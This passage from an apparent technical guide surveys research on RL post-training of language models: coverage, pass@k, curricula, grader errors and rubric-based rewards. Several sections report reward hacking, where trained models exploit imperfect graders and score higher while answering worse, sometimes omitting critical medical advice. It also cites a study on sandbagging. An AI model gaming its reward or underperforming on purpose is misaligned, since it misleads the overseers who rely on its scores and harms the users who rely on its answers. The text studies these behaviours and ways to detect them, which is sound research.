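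Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in seven text-generation datasets, using the older models GPT-2 and T5. Three had many prompts on which the model's scores were low and hardly varied. One of the three involved describing a table in a sentence, and another involved answering questions about a passage. The models often just continued the text they were given, so nearly all their answers were equally bad.

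The researchers then built small classification tasks in which they could compute the exact gradient instead of estimating it from samples. RL still improved very slowly on inputs where scores barely varied, while SFT quickly reached the maximum. For a simplified model, they proved that RL's training time grows at least in proportion to $1/\mathrm{SD}^2$, while SFT's grows at most in proportion to $\log(1/\mathrm{SD})$. With pass-or-fail scores, if the pass rate drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, the lower bound for RL becomes 1,000 times larger and the upper bound for SFT roughly doubles.

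On the questions about passages, RL alone reached a mean training reward of 0.10. Nine runs with higher learning rates, higher temperatures or a bonus for varied answers did no better. SFT followed by RL reached 0.54. When SFT used only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual training steps, RL still reached about 95% of the reward it reached after full SFT.

Today's instruction-trained models rarely ignore the task in this way, so a developer is more likely to see vanishing gradients because the task is too hard. These experiments also used correct reference answers as demonstrations, and the developer of the clinical-note model doesn't have any.

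### Demonstrations compared with a verifier's scores

*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The researchers wrote a program that generates puzzles about failed AI training runs. Each puzzle contains a broken configuration, performance summaries and log extracts. The model has to name the fault, calculate quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. A second program checks each part of the answer and gives partial credit. Because the generator supplies the correct answers, the researchers also had 1,200 ideal demonstrations.

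They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO, or SFT followed by GRPO. Each GRPO run lasted 60 steps and used 7,680 sampled answers. The table gives mean scores out of 1. The last column covers puzzles whose wording and settings differed from those in training.

| Training | 200 hard puzzles | 241 altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| RL only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
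| SFT, then RL | 0.830 | 0.858 |

On the hard puzzles, SFT gained 52 points out of 100 and RL gained 1.6. The main test of what RL adds after SFT used 180 of these puzzles and showed a gain of 0.22 points (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51), so RL may have added nothing. On 168 of the altered puzzles, the gain was 0.33 points (interval 0.02 to 0.68). Sagtani and Garg had changed their question after SFT did unexpectedly well in a pilot, but they specified these tests in writing before the full run.

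The researchers suggest that RL added so little after SFT because the remaining errors were consistent. On 95 of the 160 hard puzzles that the SFT model hadn't mastered, its three sampled answers got identical scores. When a model misses the same part of a puzzle every time, GRPO has no better answer to reinforce. But three equal scores don't guarantee that a group of eight answers would also score equally, and the researchers present their explanation only as a hypothesis.

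It doesn't explain why RL from the base model gave a weak result, because that model already scored 0.309 through partial credit. Short training is a more likely reason. Chaudhry's GRPO runs lasted 300 steps, and Sagtani and Garg say the most obvious thing that could change their result is longer training. They also tested only one small model, trained once with each method, on synthetic puzzles from a single generator.

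Within these limits, the experiment shows that good demonstrations can help far more than scores, so a developer who can obtain some should use them before starting RL. The experiment provides less evidence about RL after SFT on mediocre demonstrations, which leave more room for improvement.

RL may also add more when developers choose carefully which tasks to practise. *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B for advertising work, leaving skills classed as suited to imitation out of the RL stage. Judged by another language model, the trained model scored higher than a frontier model on four of seven skills after SFT, and on six after SFT and RL.

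### Coverage

How far a grader can take a model depends on *coverage*, the probability that the base model already gives to good answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, summarise it for a whole set of prompts with the coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the best answer to prompt $x$, or the set of best answers if there are several. The fraction is the average number of samples needed to find one of them.

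Prompts that the model rarely answers well dominate this average. In the earlier example, 41% of the model's notes pass on routine consultations and 1% pass on difficult ones, which make up 90% of the transcripts. The coefficient is 0.1/0.41 + 0.9/0.01, or about 90 samples per good note, compared with the 20 implied by the average pass rate of 5%. If the pass rate were one in a million on just 1% of the transcripts, the coefficient would exceed 10,000.

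Huang and colleagues study a model that improves without an outside grader. The score of an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives it, so the best answer is the most probable one. This can be hard to find, although the probability of any given answer is easy to compute. They prove that, in the worst case, a method that only samples from the base model and scores the samples needs a total number of samples $m$ of at least

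$$m \gtrsim \frac{C \log |\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,\big(1 + \log(C/\epsilon)\big)},$$

up to a constant factor. Here $C$ is the limit on the coverage coefficient, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could choose from, and $\epsilon$ is the share of prompts on which the trained model may fail to give the best answer a probability above one half. Doubling $C$ nearly doubles the number of samples. Sampling several answers, keeping the best and fine-tuning on it comes close to this limit, so no cleverer way of using the same samples could do much better in the worst case.

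An outside grader should face much the same limit, since it too can score only what the model writes. Adjusting the number of samples for each prompt helps somewhat, because the model can stop early on easy prompts. Huang and colleagues also prove that RL can need far fewer samples if it explores deliberately, trying answers that might be informative even when the base model gives them low probability. This works only if the answers are related closely enough that scoring one helps predict the scores of others.

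### Whether RL adds new abilities

If training depends on coverage, RL may do no more than make a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - (1 - p_x)^k\big],$$

where $p_x$ is the pass rate on problem $x$. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows what the model can do with many attempts.

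Pass@1 and pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a 50% pass rate on each of 40 problems and a 1% pass rate on each of 60 others. Its pass@1 is 21% and its pass@256 is 95%. If RL raises the pass rate on the first 40 problems to 95% but lowers it on the other 60 to 0.1%, pass@1 rises to 38% and pass@256 falls to 54%.

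*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that RL-trained models did better than their base models on one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts per problem rose into the tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. During one training run, the share of training problems solved on one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

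The researchers also compared six RL algorithms. With each one, the trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so all six left much of the base model's ability unused. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning outscored its base model at every value of $k$ shown, presumably because the teacher's solutions contained steps the student would rarely have tried.

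One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure that counts a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. By this measure, RL-trained models did better than their base models at every $k$.

But luck probably explains only part of the pattern. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The base model produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model did so for 23 of 25. Their programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

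Another reply concerns how long models are trained and on which tasks. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite a study called ProRL, in which prolonged RL expanded what models could solve on puzzles where the base model did badly. Their own experiment gives clearer evidence, because no model could have seen its tasks in pretraining. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by patterns of coloured tape, and invented a programming language for describing the factories.

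On one family of these puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. RL with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of test cases each program passed, before switching back to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole family.

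The base model failed all 12,800 attempts, but its average pass rate could still have been as high as about one in 4,000. Language models almost never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the claim that RL can't go beyond the base model is hard to test literally. For most practical purposes, a model that goes from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in two has gained an ability.

As of 2026, researchers still disagree about whether RL can help when the base model almost never succeeds. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal argument that a family of RL methods cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. It also reviews evidence that models find new solutions when the tasks are unfamiliar and training is long enough. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL with a verifier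 improves arithmetic by changing the model's final output probabilities, and leaves its internal representation of reasoning errors largely unchanged.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views by arguing that RL improves small steps the model can already do, which lets it complete long chains of steps that were previously out of reach. Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. If training raises each step to 90%, it solves the problem 59% of the time, even though none of the steps is new.

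RL can also both widen and narrow the range of problems a model can solve in the same run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts. Some that were unsolvable at first became solvable, but as training continued, the model lost the ability to solve more and more of the others. Updates on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while updates on problems the model often solved could lower it. To train with GRPO on problems where all eight attempts fail, a developer needs more samples or a different baseline.

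A developer can check for both effects by sampling many answers to each prompt before and after training. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) sorts problems into those solved by both models, only the base model, only the trained model, or neither. These counts are noisy when successes are rare. If a problem's pass rate is one in 256 both before and after training, and each model gets 256 attempts, the problem will still appear gained or lost 46% of the time. Comparing two sets of samples from the base model shows how many such changes to expect by chance.

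### Starting from a few demonstrations

A developer whose scores are all zero should first check whether the zeros reflect the quality of the outputs, because the model may be writing good notes that the grader can't parse. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, advises checking whether scores vary within each group, whether the code that extracts the answer works, and how the format is rewarded.

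If the failures are genuine, a small set of demonstrations is often the quickest fix. Raising the pass rate from 0.1% to 5% increases the share of groups of eight with at least one passing answer from 0.8% to 34%. The demonstrations don't have to be ideal, because they only need to get the model to produce good answers some of the time. They can come from a teacher model, clinicians or repaired attempts. For models that perform below their ability, *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that SFT on weak demonstrations followed by RL worked reliably, while neither was reliable alone.

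### Partial credit

A grader that checks several requirements can score each one separately instead of giving a single verdict. In the earlier example with 20 independent requirements, only 1.2% of drafts meet them all, so with a pass-or-fail grader, 91% of groups of eight contain no passing draft. If the score is the number of requirements met, some drafts score higher than others in almost every group.

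Partial credit works only if the task divides into parts and the model does better on some attempts than on others. On many of Sagtani and Garg's puzzles, the SFT model did no better on any one attempt than on the rest.

A model can also get stuck on partly correct answers. When Sun and colleagues kept rewarding the share of test cases passed, progress stopped after about 100 steps, and fewer than 0.01% of the programs passed every test. They therefore had to switch to rewarding only programs that passed every test. Even at a full-pass rate of 0.01%, 450 steps with 768 programs each would produce about 35 complete solutions for RL to reinforce. For clinical notes, the developer could reward individual criteria until some notes meet all of them, then reward only notes that do.

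### Easier prompts

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested what works when the model never succeeds and there are no demonstrations. The task was to find a path in a star-shaped network, where several branches leave a central point and only one reaches the target. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved the hard version, which had ten branches with ten points each.

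Four RL methods failed completely on the hard version, although all of them worked on a small network that the model could already solve about 20% of the time. One was a simple method related to GRPO. Two others score each reasoning step by how much it changes the chance of finishing correctly. This is meant to give the model feedback before it reaches a correct answer, but if every continuation fails, the chance is zero before and after each step, so every step scores zero.

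One of these step-scoring methods has a different model, the helper, finish the solution. Prakash and Buvanesh tried it with helpers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard networks. Many steps received scores that looked useful, but the trained model still failed and often ended up repeating characters. The researchers suspect that the helpers worked too differently from the model being trained. The remaining method rewards a model for succeeding at least once in a batch of attempts, which should encourage variety. It became unstable, probably because it penalises failures heavily when nearly every attempt fails.

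The plain method also learned the hard version when half the training examples were easier networks, with five branches of five points each. A model trained only on these easier networks solved about 65% of the hard ones, and a model trained on the mixture solved about 85%.

The easier examples helped only if they required the same skill as the hard ones. With two branches of five points, the model learned to try two branches and then give up. With five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer directly and never to backtrack from a wrong branch. In both cases it solved the easy half of the data and made no progress on the hard half.

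These experiments used one small model and one artificial task, but the lesson carries over to choosing transcripts. Suppose the model fails on long consultations because it loses track of changes in the patient's medication. Short consultations about a single prescription may not help, since the model can copy the one drug mentioned. Short consultations in which the doctor changes a dose would give the model practice at tracking changes. The developer can test a candidate set with little compute by training on it alone and checking whether any notes on the hard transcripts begin to pass.

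### Hints and partial solutions

If no suitable easy prompts exist, the developer can make a hard prompt easier by including part of the answer. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. It completes the solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If the prompt already contains the first seven steps, the model succeeds 12.5% of the time, and 66% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. Once the model finishes reliably from there, the developer can supply six steps, then five, and so on until the prompt contains none. For a clinical note, the partial answer might be a list of the facts the note must mention.

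This is a way to reach the problems that ordinary RL leaves out. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model most needs new ways of reasoning for problems at the edge of its ability, but those problems give it no reward to learn from.

Hints require a correct beginning, which may be hard to find for a task without ideal answers but is easier to obtain than a complete solution. An engineer who can't write a faster routine may still be able to suggest a promising way to store the data, and the model can then try many ways of completing the program. The developer should measure progress on prompts without hints, because a model can become very good at finishing solutions that it would never have started.

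## How errors in the grader limit the result

A model that learns from a grader can do better than any available demonstrator, but the grader's mistakes still limit it. Suppose a grader passes 95% of good notes and 10% of bad ones. If 5% of the base model's notes are good, 1,000 notes include 50 good ones and 950 bad ones. The grader passes about 48 of the good notes and 95 of the bad ones, so two-thirds of the accepted notes are bad.

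The same grader does much better with a stronger model.

| Good notes before filtering | Good notes among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 97% |

Grading errors therefore do the most damage where the base model is weakest. Filtering still helps when only 5% of the model's notes are good, because it raises the share of good notes in the training set to 33%. But to raise that share to 90%, the grader could pass only about one bad note in 180. Passing every good note instead of 95% of them would raise the share only from 33% to 34%, so a developer with a weak model should usually make the grader stricter, even if it then rejects some good notes.

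Grader errors complicate the earlier advice about difficult prompts. If 41% of the notes on routine consultations are good, but only 1% of the notes on difficult ones are, then 87% of the routine notes the grader accepts are good, compared with 9% of the difficult notes it accepts. Giving difficult consultations more weight corrects the bias towards easy prompts, but it also adds bad notes to the training set.

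### Random errors, consistent errors and omissions

If the grader's errors are random, it may reject a bad note on one reading and accept it on the next. Each round of filtering then multiplies the ratio of good notes to bad ones by 9.5. A model that copied the accepted notes perfectly would go from 5% good notes to 33%, then 83%, then 98%. Reinforcement learning (RL) also averages out random errors. Good notes earn an average reward of 0.95 and bad ones 0.10, against an overall mean of 0.14, so training makes bad notes less probable on average. Individual updates are noisy because 38% of groups of eight contain accepted notes but no good ones.

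Repeating the filtering doesn't remove consistent errors. If a grader always passes certain bad notes because they are long or sound confident, those notes pass in every round, and the share of good notes stays at 33%. RL can make this worse because the bad notes that pass are twice as common as the good ones at the start, and the policy gradient at first raises the probability of the more common kind faster. As training continues, the model may also write notes that are longer or sound more confident than any the base model wrote.

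A grader can also omit something that matters. A rubric might check that a note records the allergies and the treatment plan, but not that a doctor can find them quickly. Filtering has little effect on such a quality unless it is correlated with something the rubric rewards. RL can eliminate it entirely if that raises the score on other criteria.

Repair gives a bad note several chances to pass. If revisions fix nothing and the grader's errors are random, 10% of bad notes pass the first check and 41% pass by the fifth. If the errors are consistent, revision can stop as soon as a note has the feature that the grader overrates. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, similarly found that when a model checked and revised its own solutions to hard problems, its scores for them rose from round to round while their accuracy barely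 changed.

### Over-optimisation

When a model trains against an imperfect grader for long enough, the grader's score can keep rising while true quality peaks and then falls. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*. Measuring it takes a lot of human work, because people would have to judge the answers at every stage of training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured the result with the gold model. They used both RL and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the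 one that the proxy scores highest.

Write $d$ for the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised and original models. The gold score followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. With a larger $\alpha$, the gold score improves faster at first, and with a larger $\beta$, it peaks earlier. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score would peak at 1 when the proxy picks the best of about 150 answers, and fall to 0.66 when it picks the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

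Random noise alone doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the gold score and the noise have equal variance, then the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score instead of falling. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise must have another form or the proxy makes another kind of error.

Larger proxies and more comparisons improved gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, so it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve in methods that train directly on comparisons, without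 a separate reward model, and correcting for length didn't prevent the decline.

More comparisons help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For a simplified setting, they prove that the gain in true quality is at most roughly

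$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, moving further from the original model can't raise this limit. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the limit by only about 40%.

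In the experiments, the highest gold score grew with the number of comparisons as the theory predicted, even when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, it was unclear from the data whether the score grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$ or $\log M$, but both are very slow. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model, and they used no human labels.

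### From a rubric to a score

When a language model grades with a rubric, developers usually combine its verdicts on the separate criteria in a weighted average:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a common mistake had a weight of 0.9. They call this *explicit aggregation*. In *implicit aggregation*, the grading model reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

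The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench and tested on 1,000 others. HealthBench is a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The rubric-trained models in the table used implicit aggregation.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, score from 1 to 10 with no rubric | 23.9% |
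| RL, score from 1 to 10 with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, machine-written rubrics made without reference answers | 32.0% |
| RL, machine-written rubrics made from reference answers | 35.9% |
| RL, human-written rubrics | 34.8% |

RL with rubrics scored far higher than SFT on expert answers. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini provided both the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the gain may come from learning what this grader accepts. Reference answers improved the machine-written rubrics, and training with rubrics written without reference answers did no better than scoring against a reference answer.

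A developer with no ideal answers may need experts to write or check the rubrics. In *Rubricon* (2026), the best automatic method's average correlation with human rubrics was only 0.43. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write rubrics that match people's preferences between research reports. On new reports, the rubrics matched those preferences for about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

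### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

A weighted average lets minor successes offset a serious failure. Suppose the rubric for a clinical note has one essential criterion (recording allergies), one criterion about avoiding invented findings, one important criterion (a plan that matches the diagnosis) and four optional ones. A short note that meets the first three criteria but no optional ones scores 2.6 out of 3.8, or 0.68. A longer note that leaves out a penicillin allergy but meets all the other criteria scores 2.8 out of 3.8, or 0.74.

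*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this problem in medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a weighted average of rubric criteria and measured two scores on HealthBench. The first used criteria specific to each prompt, similar to those in training. The second used criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers had kept out of training, such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. The first score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the second fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

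After training, the model wrote four times as much. In one case, advice to call an ambulance appeared only after more than 2,000 characters. But cutting the answers by 42% didn't change the physician score, so length wasn't the main cause.

The researchers could see the problem before training by editing the original model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording changed it. A developer can test a rubric the same way in an afternoon by deleting the allergy from 100 good notes and checking how far their scores fall.

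One remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only if the answer meets all of them. When the researchers did this without changing the wording, the model recovered about a third of the loss. They then added a condition to each group that removes its credit, such as delaying urgent care. This version reached a physician score of 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Ordinary SFT on answers supplied with the rubric dataset beat the untrained model on the physician criteria, but accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%.

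A better grading model fixes only some of these problems. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had three frontier models check the criteria that the grader had newly accepted. The table shows the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three models rejected.

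| Grader in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak grader, a growing share of the model's apparent progress was false. This is what we would expect, because once the model has made the easy improvements, it rarely meets the remaining criteria, so more of the passes it receives are grader mistakes. The HealthBench score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the score was still rising at the end of training.

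Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. In about a third of them, the grader passed an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific point. Developers can reduce the first kind by splitting compound criteria, though this also creates more small items on which a model can collect points.

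The strong grader also couldn't detect what the rubric omitted. Judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric but the original when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some qualities can decline even when the rubric includes them, because the model gives them up for a higher total score.

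### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Comparing two notes may be easier for a grader than scoring each one reliably. If it gives eight decent notes 0.8 each, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) learns nothing from them, but comparing them in pairs may still reveal which are better. Comparisons need only the right order, so it doesn't matter if the grader is generous or harsh overall. The average win rate is also always one half, so the model can't raise every note's win rate at once. However, the grader has to choose a winner even when all the notes are equally bad.

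In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write short stories. For each prompt, the model wrote eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. A story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The researchers started with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, giving the newest criterion half the total weight. They chose this interval after training models on a single criterion for 200 steps. Scores on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

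Judging one criterion at a time also makes the reward easier to learn from. The researchers calculate that if a judge combines ten equally important criteria into one verdict, the verdict gives roughly a hundredth as much information about any one criterion as a separate comparison would. But separate comparisons require many more calls to the grader. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require 364 comparisons per prompt.

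GPT-5.2 judged the results on FictionBench, a benchmark of short stories. The table shows how often the trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its base model.

| Reward | Whole rubric from the start | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain came from using comparisons. Adding criteria gradually brought another 4 points with comparisons but no gain without them. Those 4 points may be due to chance, because the win rate ranged from 73.9% to 81.0% depending on the order of the criteria. On another writing benchmark, using comparisons with the whole rubric from the start scored slightly higher than the full method.

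The win rate over the base model rose with size, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. Each model learned from a copy of itself, so this rise is consistent with larger models being better at recognising good stories. The win rate also depended on the test judge. On a third benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model's win rate was 69.3% with GPT-5.2 as the judge but 59.2% with Claude 4.5 Opus.

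Comparisons helped less on HealthBench, where the full method improved the score by 14.6%, compared with 13.4% for absolute scores with gradually added criteria. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria are easier to check, so absolute scores already work well. Their models also improved on the criteria that physicians had agreed on, unlike the model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. This is probably because Motwani and colleagues based their training criteria on HealthBench's own rubrics, so the training covered what the test measured.

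People agreed that the stories had improved. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. The researchers ran this test themselves. It compared the trained model only with its base model, so it doesn't show whether people can tell the difference between comparisons and absolute scores.

A separate study with human raters gives weaker support for rubric training. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) used rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that writes research reports. In a blind test, raters compared 30 pairs of reports from this model and DR Tulu-8B, a similar model. They preferred the DEEPRUBRIC model's report in 12 pairs and DR Tulu-8B's in 8, and had no preference in 10. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 20 decided pairs would happen about half the time.

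### Improving the grader during training

A grader that works well at first may fail once the model starts making different mistakes. One response is to update the rubric during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compared pairs of answers during RL to find criteria that the rubric had missed. Adding these criteria improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone.

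A developer can also train the grader. Models find mistakes more easily when they can see a correct solution, so Wu and Raghunathan gave one copy of Qwen3-8B a problem, a reference solution and an attempt, and asked it to explain what was wrong with the attempt. They then used on-policy distillation to train another copy to give similar feedback without the reference solution, and added RL to make its verdicts more accurate.

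On science questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly less than a fifth of the time, its accuracy stayed at about 11% when it repeatedly checked and revised its answers with the untrained verifier, but rose to 42% with the trained one. The trained verifier was also more reliable on mathematics. When both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, three to five times as many of those accepted by the trained verifier were correct. SFT on the better-informed copy's feedback didn't help.

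The trained verifier can also help train the model that writes the answers. When that model practised revising its solutions with the verifier's feedback, its first-attempt accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, although further ordinary RL had stopped helping. The reward still depended on known final answers, so this isn't a solution for tasks that lack them.

The method needs reference solutions only for the training problems. A developer with 50 excellent clinical notes might show them to a copy of the grader as well as use them for SFT. Nobody has shown that 50 would be enough, and when many notes are acceptable, an attempt that differs from the reference isn't necessarily wrong.

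*Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps people involved. It presents VeriFine, a system for models that explain and choose actions in driving and robot navigation. Claude Opus 5 scored the driving explanations with a rubric, and a much smaller model, trained to imitate those scores, provided the rewards for RL. When progress stalled, or the judge's scores and performance on a fixed test stopped changing together, the system selected difficult cases for people to review. The reviewers and the system then discussed their disagreements and revised the rubric.

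The first small judge's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.72 on the first set of cases, but at only 0.07 on a later, harder set. After revision, the correlation on the harder set was 0.74. The 0.07 probably exaggerates how badly the judge was doing overall, because the system looked for cases where the judge's scores were uncertain or inconsistent. But it shows that a judge can be accurate on average and almost useless on the cases where the model most needs help.

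Over three rounds, the driving model's score rose from 60.6 to 71.6, as measured by a separate judge that used human-written references. Each round retrained the model from the same starting point for the same number of steps, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. But the system changed the training examples as well as the judge, so both may have contributed. In robot navigation, the system used the judge to choose demonstrations for SFT, and the score rose from 68.1 to 77.6. Improving a grader can therefore help a developer who never uses RL.

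### Detecting a failing grader

The grader's score keeps rising during over-optimisation, so it can't reveal the problem. The most reliable check is human judgment on prompts that the developer keeps out of training. For the clinical-note model, clinicians could repeat the earlier blind test on 200 held-out transcripts, this time comparing notes from the current and original models. They should first judge each note as a whole, without the rubric, because people who follow the rubric may overlook whatever it leaves out.

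Clinicians should also check a sample of accepted notes. If 30% of 200 accepted notes are bad, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether to tighten the grader. They should review some rejected notes too, since the grader may be discarding an unusual but good style. The developer should repeat the check during training, because the grader's error rates on the base model's notes may not apply to the trained model's notes.

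Human judgments are expensive, so a second grading model can check the first between rounds of human review. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scored the model's answers to unfamiliar prompts with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It tracked the difference between the two scores and the share of criteria that the training judge accepted but the stronger judge rejected. If both measures grow while the training score rises, the model is probably exploiting the training judge.

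A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two graders each pass 95% of good notes and 10% of bad ones, and their errors are independent, requiring both to pass a note raises the share of good notes among those that pass from 33%, as in the earlier example, to 83%. If they make the same mistakes, the share stays at 33%. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak and a strong grader made similar mistakes, which suggests that real graders fall between these two cases.

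Strong judges can also contradict each other. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared science answers from before and after rubric training, without seeing the rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. A developer using either judge alone would have been confident in its conclusion, so a disagreement like this is a reason to have people compare the answers.

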